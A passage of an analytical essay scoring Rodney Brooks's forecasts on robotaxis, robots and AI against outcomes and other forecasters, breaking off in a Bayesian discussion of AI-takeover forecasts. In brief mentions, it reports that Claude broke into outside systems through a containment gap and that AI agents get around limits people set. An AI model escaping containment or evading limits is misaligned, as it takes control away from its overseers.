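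Both accounts can be true. At an average of 15 miles an hour, a car takes 10 to 20 minutes to cover 2.5 to 5 miles, and 2–4% of that time is between 12 and 48 seconds. If each assistant helps one car at a time, one person could look after 25 to 50 cars on average, while a conventional taxi needs a driver the whole time.

The average is a poor guide to days when many cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut spread across San Francisco, and stopped Waymos blocked intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said, in an account Brooks quotes, that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but "may occasionally request a confirmation check". They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and had its cars pull over.

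If 1,000 cars are on the road and each needs help 3% of the time, about 30 assistants will be busy at any moment. If a power cut makes a fifth of the cars ask for help at once, Waymo needs 200. Waymo later said it was giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. Brooks thought the confirmation checks looked like a safeguard from early testing that Waymo should have made unnecessary before it had so many cars. He also asked what would happen after an earthquake, when the mobile network might fail and the staff might have their own safety to worry about.

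These are good reasons to think that Waymo's taxis still depend on people. Reimer agrees, describing them as "highly automated" with many people behind the scenes. Remote help is also limited because a car has to detect a problem before it can request help, as the construction zones may illustrate.

### One definition for both taxi forecasts

In January 2025 Brooks conceded that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for 2032 at the earliest. He still didn't mark the forecast as a miss, saying that people were involved in operating the cars and that regular users knew the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped.

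The complaint about stopping places has some basis, since Waymo chooses where to pick him up and has dropped him half a block from his house in the rain. But his 2018 list contrasted free choice of stopping places with marked stops like those for buses, and Waymo's service is clearly closer to free choice. His verdict therefore depends mainly on Waymo's use of remote staff.

Yet in July 2026 he relaxed that objection for the 50-city forecast because the world had changed, but left this forecast open, so the same cars count as driverless taxis for one and not the other. In the same post, he used Waymo's remote staff as an example of why a company hadn't delivered what it promised.

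Applying one rule to every forecast gives these results:

| Forecast | If remote help disqualifies a service | If remote help is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First restricted service, NET 2021 | Right | Wrong if greater Phoenix counts |
| 10 cities, NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| 50 cities, NET 2028 | Almost certainly right | Very likely right |
| Free choice of stops, NET 2032 | Still open | Wrong by at least eight years |

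Brooks can defend the strict rule. In January 2019, almost two years before Waymo opened to the public, he wrote that truly driverless meant "no human driver in the vehicle, or even operating it remotely", so he didn't invent the objection to rescue a failing forecast. But advising a car is different from operating it, and he didn't clearly rule out advice until January 2021, after the Chandler opening, when he urged reporters to ask whether a remote person could do anything at all, even set a point for a stuck car to drive to.

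In January 2024 he wrote that he was embarrassed to have believed that Cruise's cars were driving themselves. Three years earlier he had rejected Waymo's service under the same rule because it had remote overseers. He had taken almost forty Cruise rides without noticing the remote help, which suggests that it played only a small part in them.

His strongest argument is that companies wanted driverless taxis to avoid paying drivers, and remote staff reduce that saving. But if Vogt's figures were roughly right, a company needs only a few remote assistants for every hundred drivers it replaces, so it keeps most of the saving on driving. It does have to pay other people to clean, charge and rescue the cars, jobs that a human taxi driver often does.

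He could better defend the 2032 forecast by citing his 2018 condition that the milestones meant viable businesses. At the end of 2025 Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year, and he thinks the company has spent well over $10 billion. If Waymo isn't yet viable, the forecast could stay open without any argument about remote staff. His notes on the forecast don't make this case, though, and it will become harder to make if Waymo keeps growing.

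If a taxi that gets remote help doesn't count as driverless, then the United States has no driverless taxi service, even though people take half a million rides a week in taxis without drivers. It seems more sensible to allow remote help and count the forecast as a miss.

This hardly changes his overall score. His hit rate on settled NET forecasts is 92% with this one counted as a miss, 96% under the strict rule, and 88% if remote help is allowed and greater Phoenix also counts. But the 2032 forecast was his boldest claim about what driverless taxis would be unable to do, and Waymo did it within seven years of the forecast.

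He was much closer on how widely the taxis would spread. In July he assumed that Waymo would finish 2026 with ten cities and would then have to quintuple in a year to reach 50. It finished with 13 to 15, so it needs to grow by a factor of 3.3 to 3.8. It grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3 in 2026, and the same growth again would give it 34 to 45 cities. Counting San Jose and other large neighbouring cities separately would raise the total. The forecast will probably hold, but by a smaller margin than he suggested.

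### What the executives promised

Brooks wrote his forecasts in reply to people who were far more confident. In March 2017 he copied a list of predictions from a website that tracked when carmakers, parts suppliers and ride companies expected to have level 4 or level 5 cars. Of the 20 predictions he tracks, 18 were due by the end of 2025. By his count, none of those 18 has come true, even late.

He counted 21 predictions in January 2021 and 23 a year later, so the exact fraction is a little uncertain. He also judges them by a strict definition of self-driving, but few more would count as correct under a looser one. Waymo's success doesn't fulfil Audi's prediction of full autonomy by 2017. Uber, which had also hoped to replace its drivers, gave away its self-driving division in December 2020, along with $400 million in cash. The closest to an exception is Jaguar and Land Rover's prediction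 of fully autonomous cars by 2024. Waymo's taxis are mostly Jaguars, but Waymo supplies the system that drives them.

Musk has made similar promises about Tesla every year since 2014. In April 2019 he said a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Brooks and the AI investor Kai-Fu Lee doubted this and jokingly agreed to eat every one of them at the end of that year, but no Tesla robotaxis were on the road by then.

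Brooks clearly judged the industry's promises better than the executives making them. That is useful evidence about the executives, who had shares to sell and rivals to impress, but outdoing them is a low standard for a forecaster. His forecast for a taxi service with free choice of stops was no closer than theirs. An executive who had promised such a service for 2020 would have been about four years too early, while Brooks was at least eight years too late.

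### Roads that nobody rebuilt

Several of Brooks's other forecasts were too optimistic because he expected governments and companies to adapt roads to driverless cars. He thought the left lane of Route 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley would be the first reserved for them, but by January 2022 builders were turning it into a toll lane with no special provision for driverless cars. A national consortium had worked on automated highways in the 1990s, but he thinks the promise of cars that needed no special roads ended interest in the idea. He made the same mistake about garages where cars would park themselves. In 2022 he admitted to hubris for assuming that others would see things his way.

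The forecasts held anyway, but the mistake behind them probably also explains why Brooks's forecast about free choice of stops failed. He expected special lanes and marked stops to come early, because they would make driving easier for the cars, and an unrestricted taxi service to come much later. Waymo skipped most of the early steps and put its cars on ordinary streets. Deployment friction slows a machine less when it can use existing infrastructure, even a physical machine like a taxi.

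His forecast that a major city will close an area to human drivers by 2031 also depends on governments adapting to self-driving cars. In July 2026 he could think of no city, except perhaps Singapore, that had considered such a closure. If no city does it in time, this will be his third missed BY forecast.

### Electric cars and flying cars

Brooks predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, which some people on Twitter called pessimistic. The share was 1.7% in 2020. It reached a record 10.5% in the third quarter of 2025, as buyers rushed to claim a federal tax credit before it ended, and then fell again. The forecast is safe, but making it required judging American policy as much as technology. In Norway, which taxes petrol cars heavily, electric cars made up 89% of sales in 2024.

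He also said that no American, however rich, would be able to buy a flying car before 2036. The chief executive of one company told him in March 2026 that it had sold six single-seat electric aircraft for $4 million each, but these don't meet the forecast's definition of a flying car because they can't drive on roads. Even the air taxis that companies now promote as flying cars had not entered commercial service by July 2026. Joby, one of the leading American companies, completed a piloted flight between two places in Dubai in November 2025. The German company Lilium has declared bankruptcy twice.

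## How have the forecasts about robots and general AI fared?

Robots have improved even more slowly than Brooks expected, so none of his "no earlier than" (NET) dates for them has clearly failed. He has done worse on AI software. He put very little about it on his 2018 list, and some of the opinions he published alongside the list now look wrong.

The table shows the main forecasts. As before, BY marks a latest year and NIML ("not in my lifetime") means not before 2050.

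| Forecast of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular press starts running stories that the deep-learning era is over | BY 2020 | Right | Wrong |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | NET 2023, BY 2027 | Right (LLMs) | Right if LLMs count; otherwise BY still open |
| Conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Lab demo NET 2023; in use 2025 | Too optimistic about 2025 | Roughly right |
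| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | Open | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demo NET 2026; expensive product NET 2030; affordable product NET 2035 | Lab demo right; products open | Lab demo probably right; products open |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | NET 2028 | Right (called early) | Very likely right |
| Robot that takes a package from the van to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025; in use NET 2028 | Both right (2028 called early) | Lab demo right; 2028 very likely right |
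| AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open | Open, with no agreed test |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open | Open |
| Robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people as a six-year-old understands them | NIML | Open | Open, with no agreed test |

Four more forecasts in the same group were about opinion. Three concerned when academics, technical journalists and venture capitalists would see the limits of deep learning. In the fourth, Brooks said that the press and researchers would not move beyond the Turing test before 2022. In this test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He had hoped people would realise that it was a poor measure of progress, but instead machines became too good for it. In January 2023 Brooks noticed that journalists writing about ChatGPT didn't mention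 the test, and wrote that the performance of such systems "pushes way past the old comparisons".

### Homes, porches and bathrooms

In 2021 Amazon released a home robot called Astro, which Brooks considered a necessary step towards a machine that could get around any home. A year later it did not seem to have caught on. By January 2026, Brooks was impressed by how well Astro and a robot vacuum from the company Matic found their way around, but neither could handle steps. Children of three or four can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb the stairs and open a door with a kind of handle they have never seen. Dancing humanoids don't change his mind, because their makers optimise each routine for a particular floor. In July he added that the "homes" in humanoid companies' demonstrations are film sets, with wide walkways and nobody else around.

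Nobody has shown a robot that can carry a package the last ten yards to a front door either. A carmaker and a humanoid company filmed the idea in 2019, with a wide pavement, one scooter in the way and three steps. Brooks thinks robots are not much closer to handling even those conditions. Food-delivery robots already on some pavements avoid the difficult part because one person loads them, the customer unloads them, and a remote operator helps when they get stuck. When a reader mentioned such robots in 2018, Brooks agreed that they would be very useful, but not to somebody too frail to carry a package up the steps.

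His forecast about care for the elderly is safe because there has been so little progress. In 2018 he expected single-purpose machines to come first and clutter up old people's houses. By July 2026 he knew of no machine that could reliably do even one of the tasks he had listed, such as getting somebody out of bed. He says he was "way too optimistic" that funders would pay for the basic research.

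In the same post, Brooks wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home-robot products are "in real danger", because nobody has demonstrated the required ability in a laboratory. This is odd, because a NET forecast can fail only if the product arrives early, and delays make that less likely. He seems to have also treated the dates as rough estimates of when the robots would arrive. Many of his robot dates were too optimistic as estimates, but judging them as NET forecasts hides this error.

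Among robot hands, Brooks saw real progress only in suction grippers, and he wrote in January 2026 that learning methods "have failed to accelerate performance" in other kinds. That was too sweeping, as Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding π0.7 model showed three months later. π0.7 was still a research system, so his 2030 date isn't yet in doubt. Brooks never defined dexterity, and when a reader asked for a test in 2018, he replied, "I'll know a dexterous robot when I shake hands with it!" His 2040 date may therefore be hard to judge.

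### Do LLMs count as "beyond deep learning"?

Brooks forecast that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would arrive no earlier than 2023, and he says LLMs became that thing in 2023. The Los Angeles Times agreed. But LLMs are deep-learning systems, so he is right only if he meant the phrase more loosely than it appears.

Brooks's best evidence is the 2018 exchange in which he predicted a new "poster child" for AI. A reader he addressed as Yann had objected that the general idea of deep learning was not going away, and Brooks replied that he only expected the hype to move on. His proposed test was that applicants to the best graduate schools would mention the new thing more often than deep learning. He had also written that somebody must already be working on it and have published papers. That fits LLMs well, since *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced the network design behind them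 in June 2017.

Yann suggested replacing "deep learning" throughout with "supervised learning", which means training on examples that people have labelled with the right answer. With that wording, Brooks would clearly have been right, because LLMs learn mainly by predicting the next word in unlabelled text.

His later notes, however, suggest that he relaxed his standard as LLMs became more famous. In January 2021 he saw no real candidates for the next big thing, although OpenAI had shown GPT-3, an early LLM, the year before. In January 2022 he saw two or three, but set them aside as "all coming out of the now tradition of deep learning". In January 2023, a month after ChatGPT's release, he thought the answer might be "neuro-symbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with the explicit symbols of older AI, though he doubted it would last. He suggested that ChatGPT might itself be an example,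 because it contained more than a plain network. By January 2024 he had dropped this idea and named LLMs instead. New Savanna's *Rodney Brooks' most recent views on LLMs* (2024) quotes that review, in which he recalled predicting that the next big thing would arrive "certainly by 2027".

Elsewhere, Brooks treats LLMs as part of the deep-learning tradition. His August 2026 essay traces a single line of research from the model neurons of 1943 to today's LLMs, which he called "sixty years in the research making". One of his 2025 forecasts is that researchers will explore systems "well beyond" the artificial neurons of 1960, on which he says the recent successes depend, but that no clear winner will emerge by 2036. If "beyond deep learning" in his 2018 forecast meant a new kind of neural network, the 2025 forecast implies that the earlier one will miss its deadline by at least eight years.

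On balance, he was right about when public attention would shift, though he admits he was lucky with the date. He was wrong to expect that progress would require something other than deep learning. His forecast about the popular press failed for much the same reason, since in 2020 deep learning was about to lead to its most famous products.

### Has the conversational agent arrived?

Brooks expected a conversational agent with a long memory to be in use in 2025, and to spread quickly because people already had smart speakers at home. In January 2024 he counted the forecast as half a success. People could now talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns, but it remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote "I was too optimistic", and said an LLM would need "some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous model updating".

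This seems too harsh. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a way to save facts about a user, and in April 2025 it let ChatGPT draw on past conversations as well. Rival assistants have similar features. The software finds relevant material from earlier conversations and adds it to the text the model reads before answering, without changing the model's weights. An assistant that hears about a daughter's exam on Monday can ask on Friday how it went, which is a crude version of the episodic memory Brooks wanted.

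A sceptic could say that looking up notes about somebody is a poor substitute for getting to know them. The software may miss the important note or find one that is out of date. One of Brooks's readers warned in 2018 that conversational systems look fine at first but lose coherence over time, which is still a reasonable complaint. Some people would also dispute the half that Brooks granted, because regular users soon learn to recognise the phrases a chatbot repeats.

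Still, his 2018 wording required only that the agent carry long-term context and not easily repeat itself. In 2026 he set a much higher standard, asking for an agent that talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations". He also added conditions when he judged the home-robot demonstration, but those helped him count his forecast as correct. Here the extra condition kept him from claiming a success, so self-interest can't explain it. He may be reluctant to credit LLMs with abilities.

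### Mice, dogs and six-year-olds

Brooks's forecast about a mouse could be the next to cause an argument. He said that before 2030 no AI system would have an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, in which no day repeats another. In 2018 he noted that explaining this would take a whole blog post, and eight years later the table still had that note and no explanation. An AI agent that keeps notes from one day to the next arguably meets part of the description already. Unless he defines "the level of a mouse" before 2030, nobody will be able to tell whether he was right.

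A reader named Tony pointed out a weakness in Brooks's forecast about a robot dog. The robot only has to *seem* as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a real one. Tony thought developers could use shortcuts to give people something like the company of a pet within five years. Brooks replied by praising the dexterity of dogs' paws and mouths, but the forecast doesn't mention dexterity. A robot with an LLM and a good memory could seem attentive to many owners long before 2048, so this may be the remaining date most likely to prove wrong.

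Whether the forecast about a six-year-old's understanding has held depends on what counts as a "real idea" of people. An LLM can explain why a child in a story is sad, and a company could already put that LLM in a robot. Brooks would presumably deny that the robot had any real idea of the child, and he has not described an experiment that could prove him wrong.

### Dates for general AI

None of the scorecard's dates is for general AI, but Brooks has given several elsewhere:

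| When | What Brooks said |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Well over a hundred years away, perhaps many hundreds |
| January 2018 | AI is less than 1% of the way to human level |
| 2018 | Even odds by 2200, in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* |
| May 2019 | Wished he had said 2300 |
| 2025 | "Could be 300 years away" |

His guess of 2200 is consistent with his made-up 1% only if progress speeds up enormously. If the 62 years from the field's founding workshop in 1956 to 2018 covered 1% of the distance, the rest would take more than 6,000 years at the same pace.

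Brooks moved his dates later during a period when AI did better than he expected. In January 2025 he wrote that LLMs "miraculously" seem to form a representation of meaning that is somewhat independent of any one language, and that nobody really understood why they worked so well. A forecaster surprised by success that nobody can explain should usually become less certain that the remaining problems will take centuries. Brooks also says nobody knows the right basis for general AI, so he could not confidently answer that LLMs are the wrong one and their success is therefore irrelevant.

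He has been more flexible about nuclear fusion. In 2018 he doubted that many people would believe any date for large-scale fusion power. By November 2026 he thought practical fusion was increasingly likely within ten to twenty years.

He also made a prediction about general AI in the 2018 post, which he has never scored because it wasn't in the tables. He wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", meaning systems each built for one job. Within five years, people were using a single LLM to translate, summarise and write programs, which was not general AI but was far more than a point solution. The prediction has held up much better for robots.

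### What Brooks has said about LLMs

Brooks's opinion of LLMs has risen steadily, but he has not moved his dates for general AI closer. In January 2023 he wrote that LLMs "may find a niche" and summed up the year in AI as "lots of froth". A year later, IFLScience's *The AI Winter Is Coming In 2024, A Top Scientist Predicts* quoted him encouraging people to "do good things with LLMs" but not to believe that general AI was close. Later that year he told TechCrunch, "I'm not saying LLMs are not important", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *MIT Robotics Pioneer Rodney Brooks On Generative AI*. By January 2026 he saw "real progress" in coding assistants, which he called a high-impact but narrow use.

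In January 2025 Brooks argued that an LLM is often "essentially looking up the question in the weights", with the answer already somewhere in its training data. This can't explain how AI solved famous open problems in mathematics, because nobody had written down the solutions. His word "often" allows for exceptions, but the exceptions matter most for judging how far the technology can go.

Brooks's complaints about reliability come partly from experience. While he was adapting a compiler to Apple's M1 chips, ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. The names looked right, but the linker, the program that joins pieces of code together, couldn't find them. A coding agent in 2026 can run the linker itself, read the error and try again. This supports his claim that putting other mechanisms around an LLM can help more than further training. It also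 means that an LLM's tendency to invent things is less of a barrier than he suggested, at least where a computer can check the answer.

### What he left off the list

Eight of the 14 rows in the robotics and AI table are about what machines will be able to do, and six of those eight are about robots. The other two are about the conversational agent and the mouse-level system. Brooks included nothing about mathematics, programming or scientific research.

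By December 2026, AI had made some of its greatest advances in those same fields, including on famous open problems in mathematics, day-long software jobs and AI research.

Brooks chose abilities that a simple animal or a nine-year-old has, and wrote beside one of them that "what is easy for humans is still very, very hard for robots". He was right, and that insight explains most of his success. But he didn't ask whether some of the hardest mental work for humans might be comparatively easy for machines.

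Marking him wrong on forecasts he never made would be unfair, since no list can cover everything. His rule of predicting only in fields he knows something about is sensible, but it doesn't excuse this omission, because he has degrees in pure mathematics, has written compilers and ran MIT's AI Laboratory.

He also holds himself to a stricter standard on rockets than on AI. In January 2026 he counted the rapid growth in Falcon 9 launches among the things he had missed, although he had made no specific forecast about it. By that standard, he also missed AI's progress in mathematics and programming, which is much closer to his own work.

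His method would probably have misled him if he had tried to forecast AI's progress in mathematics and programming. He considered anything not yet demonstrated in a laboratory to be "a long, long way off". At the start of 2018 no deep-learning system had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, and he had recently written that no program could understand code as well as a beginning student. Anyone applying his rule would have put both achievements far in the future. He shouldn't lose points for leaving them out, but without them his score is almost no evidence of how well he can predict software.

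### Five forecasts for 2036

In spring 2025 Brooks made a second set of forecasts, covering the decade to 1 January 2036. As listed by Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, they are:

- Successful quantum computers will imitate particular physical systems directly, and will mostly help with materials and physics.
- Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, and the rate of human intervention will determine whether they are profitable.
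- The robot hands in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands". Walking humanoids will be too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers invent new types of mechanical system.
- Academics will produce several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons, but no clear winner.
- The key to using LLMs well will be getting them to explain which data led to which outputs, and developers will surround them with mechanisms that keep them boxed in.

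Brooks supports the forecast about quantum computers by pointing to slow progress on their most famous task, factoring large numbers. A general-purpose quantum computer could break widely used encryption by factoring numbers of at least 1,024 bits. IBM factored 15, a four-bit number, in 2001, and by late 2024 the record was 35 bits. Brooks reckoned that reaching 1,024 bits at the same rate could take another 500 years, though his own figures (31 extra bits in 23 years, with 989 to go) give about 730. Neither estimate is reliable, because the main obstacle is the build-up of errors, and the record could jump if engineers learned to correct them. His forecast depends on his doubt that a new correction method will reach large-scale use within ten years.

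The humanoid forecast at least has a clear rival, since one chief executive has said that humanoids will be in 10% of American households by 2030. But Brooks expects companies to broaden the word "humanoid" to include machines with wheels for feet and one to three arms. If such a machine turns out to be safe around people, it won't refute a forecast about humanoids that walk.

He cited Google's Gemini as early support for his forecast about LLMs because it now gives links with its answers. Readers can use a link to check a claim, but it doesn't show which training data led the model to make it, so this is weaker evidence than he suggests. He has a better case on boxing LLMs in. In 2026, Claude broke into outside systems after a configuration mistake left a gap in the restrictions meant to contain it.

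None of the five forecasts covers what AI software will be able to do, so Brooks could be right on all five even if AI goes on to do most scientific research by 2036. This omission is harder to excuse than the one in 2018, because by 2025 people were already using LLMs to write code, and the companies building them were promising much more.

### The argument from steam

In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does* (8 November 2026), Brooks granted that neural networks and reinforcement learning were having "tremendous success after success". He argued that their success could still end, as steam power’s did.

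Brooks argues that today's learning methods may stop leading to new inventions, as steam power did, and that researchers should be working on successors now because new technologies take decades to become practical. People first used steam at scale in 1712, to pump water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later, a better design made steam engines efficient enough to run factories. Steam then powered river boats and trains, and by about 1838 ships could carry enough coal to cross an ocean and still make a profit on their cargo. The steam turbine followed in 1884 and still generates much of the world's electricity. But cars came to use other engines, and steam was unsuitable for aircraft and rockets, so by about 1900 it had stopped leading to new inventions.

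He is right that a long run of successes doesn't guarantee another. But the comparison with steam gives no reason to expect the current run to end soon. People kept finding important new uses for steam for almost two centuries, whereas deep learning has been the leading approach to AI only since about 2012.

The comparison also depends on what counts as the technology. Yann had already used it in his 2018 comment, where he likened deep learning to thermal engines rather than steam engines. Petrol engines, jets and rockets all turn heat into motion, so thermal engines remained in use after steam lost its lead. A successor to the LLM could likewise still be a deep-learning system. Unlike a steam engine, an LLM can also help engineers design its replacement.

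Brooks asks when current methods might run out and how far they could go, and answers both questions with "We do not know." That is more cautious than his remark to a reader in August that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different". It is also hard to reconcile with the view that general AI is centuries away, since methods whose limits are unknown might produce it sooner.

Brooks wants researchers to begin on successors before anyone knows when they will be needed, because the work will take decades. MIRI gives the same reason for starting early on AI safety, which Brooks called a waste of time. He could reply that researchers can test a new learning method today but can't test safeguards for a machine that doesn't exist. That reply was stronger in 2014 than it is now, because researchers can now test safeguards on AI agents that already get around some of the limits people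 set for them.

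## How does this record compare with other forecasters', and what can it say about catastrophe?

Brooks has been far more accurate about robots and cars than the best-known optimists, and somewhat more accurate than a large group of AI researchers. He made no forecasts about mathematics, where most forecasters badly underestimated AI, so his record can't be compared with theirs on that subject. Even a perfect score on his list of forecasts would be weak evidence about an AI takeover.

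### Musk, Hinton and Kurzweil

Musk was predicting driverless Teslas before Brooks started his scorecard. Electrek lists a 2015 forecast of "complete autonomy" within two years, and a 2016 promise that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) puts his forecasts off by about a decade. In 2026 he said the technology would "probably be widespread in the US" by the end of the year, but in November Tesla's taxi fleet numbered in the dozens. He did better with the Austin taxi launch of June 2025, although Fortune (2025) reported that month that the date could shift, and the cars carried employees.

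Geoffrey Hinton's best-known wrong forecast was about software. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists and a shortage of them, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. AI has also increased demand for radiologists by making scans cheaper and faster.

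Hinton conceded in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports him saying that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, a useful distinction because the advice would have been bad even if the software had arrived on time. Hinton had generalized from one task to a whole job, a mistake Brooks calls confusing performance with competence.

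Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects general AI by 2029. In an email published by Marcus (2024), he defined it as AI that can do any cognitive task an educated human can. He has also bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. Both forecasts are still open. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes the bet's rules, which call for several trials, a panel of judges and an outside foundation to announce the winner. Brooks's forecasts have no outside judge. If general AI arrived in 2050, Kurzweil's forecast would be 21 years too early, and Brooks's guess of 2200 would be 150 years too late.

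### What AI researchers expected

Musk's and Hinton's forecasts are famous partly because they were so wrong, so surveys are a fairer comparison. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers on when AI would be able to do various tasks. The median forecast was 5.6 years for folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee, 8.4 years for assembling any Lego set from its instructions, and 33.8 years for matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

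The researchers expected the laundry robot in early 2022, the Lego robot in late 2024 and the Putnam result around 2050. Brooks expected dexterous hands no earlier than 2030, and his caution has held up better. No robot has publicly met the laundry or Lego standard. Even Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding π0.7 only matched people operating the same clumsy arms. In mathematics, meanwhile, AI has moved from contest problems to famous open ones.

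*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey, taken before any of these dates arrived, in which 296 researchers expected many milestones sooner than the 2016 group had. The Lego robot was one of these milestones, and the change probably made that forecast worse.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, almost a year after ChatGPT appeared. The researchers expected AI to be able to wire a new house in 17 years and to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in 27. The mathematical problem took less than three years. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down.

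The survey question required AI to pick a problem from a list and solve it without further human input, which is close to what happened. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI had its model attempt all six open Millennium problems, with up to 10,000 agents running at once for about 88 hours. Two mathematicians had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. The company said that its researchers and agents had not seen the mathematicians' unpublished work, but could not rule out that de-identified data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

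Even after that, forecasters were too cautious. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. In November, a mathematician working with Claude proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

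A median date marks even odds, so a forecaster whose median is 2050 still allows some chance of success by 2026. The answers also depended heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers asked for a year put even odds of machines outperforming people at every task 17 years away, while those asked for the probability by a given year put them 34 years away. But however the question is worded, it looks wrong to expect machines to wire a house a decade before they solve a Millennium Prize problem.

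The surveys also show how unusual Brooks's dates for general AI are. Grace and colleagues mention a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, in which the median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for other AI experts. Working with robots seems to have added about four years to the typical estimate, but Brooks's estimate was well over a century later than either median.

### The 2022 tournament

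The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people from June to October 2022. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those.

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to the results language models achieved on three tests and to a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI achieved in July 2025. The superforecasters gave these four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

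They made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The machines removed 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Error |
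|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Fully autonomous Teslas by 2017 | Not achieved | At least nine years too early |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI better than radiologists by 2021, or 2026 at the latest | About 10% more US radiologists | Too early for the whole job |
| Kurzweil | General AI by 2029 | Open | – |
| Researchers, 2016 | Laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by 2022 | Not shown publicly | Probably too early |
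| Researchers, 2016 | Any Lego set by late 2024 | Not shown publicly | Probably too early |
| Researchers, 2016 | Level of the best Putnam entrants by about 2050 | Passed | At least 23 years too late |
| Researchers, 2023 | Wiring a new house by 2040 | Open | – |
| Researchers, 2023 | A Millennium-type problem by 2050 | Solved September 2026 | About 24 years too late |
| Tournament, 2022 | 2.3% or 8.6% chance of the Olympiad result | Achieved July 2025 | Too cautious |
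| Tournament, 2022 | 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide removed in 2024 | 0.01 million | Far too high |

### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

Forecasters tended to expect physical machines too early and AI's success in mathematics much too late. The same people made both errors in the same survey or tournament, so neither general optimism nor general pessimism can explain both.

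But the table exaggerates the pattern, because it includes only three of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey, and those three show the contrast well. The tournament questions are a better sample because the institute scored every question that had an answer, though only a few of them concerned AI.

There are also exceptions on both sides. Hinton's forecast about work done largely on a screen was too early, and *How Elon Musk's Promises for Self-Driving, AI and Robots Clashed With Reality* (Wayt, 2025) lists AI models among the promises Musk missed in 2025. Brooks's forecast about Waymo's taxi, a physical machine, was at least eight years too late. The forecasts that proved much too late mostly concern problems whose answers somebody can check, such as a proof or a test question. Most of those that proved too early depend on hardware working reliably outside a laboratory, or on institutions changing.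 This division fits the cases better than one between physical and mental tasks, though ten rows are too few to establish it.

Individual superforecasters and experts in the tournament failed to beat a simple rule of predicting no change. A result like Brooks's near-tie with someone who always says "not yet" is therefore normal, even for people with excellent records.

### How far does a good record carry over?

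Suppose a forecaster with a good record on robots dismisses the idea of an AI takeover this century. The record should make that opinion more persuasive only if good judgement about robots goes with good judgement about takeover. Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much this matters. All the numbers here are assumptions chosen for illustration:

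- Before hearing from the forecaster, a reader puts the chance of a takeover this century at 10%.
- Half of all forecasters are good judges of takeover. A good judge dismisses it 90% of the time if none is coming, and 20% of the time if one is.
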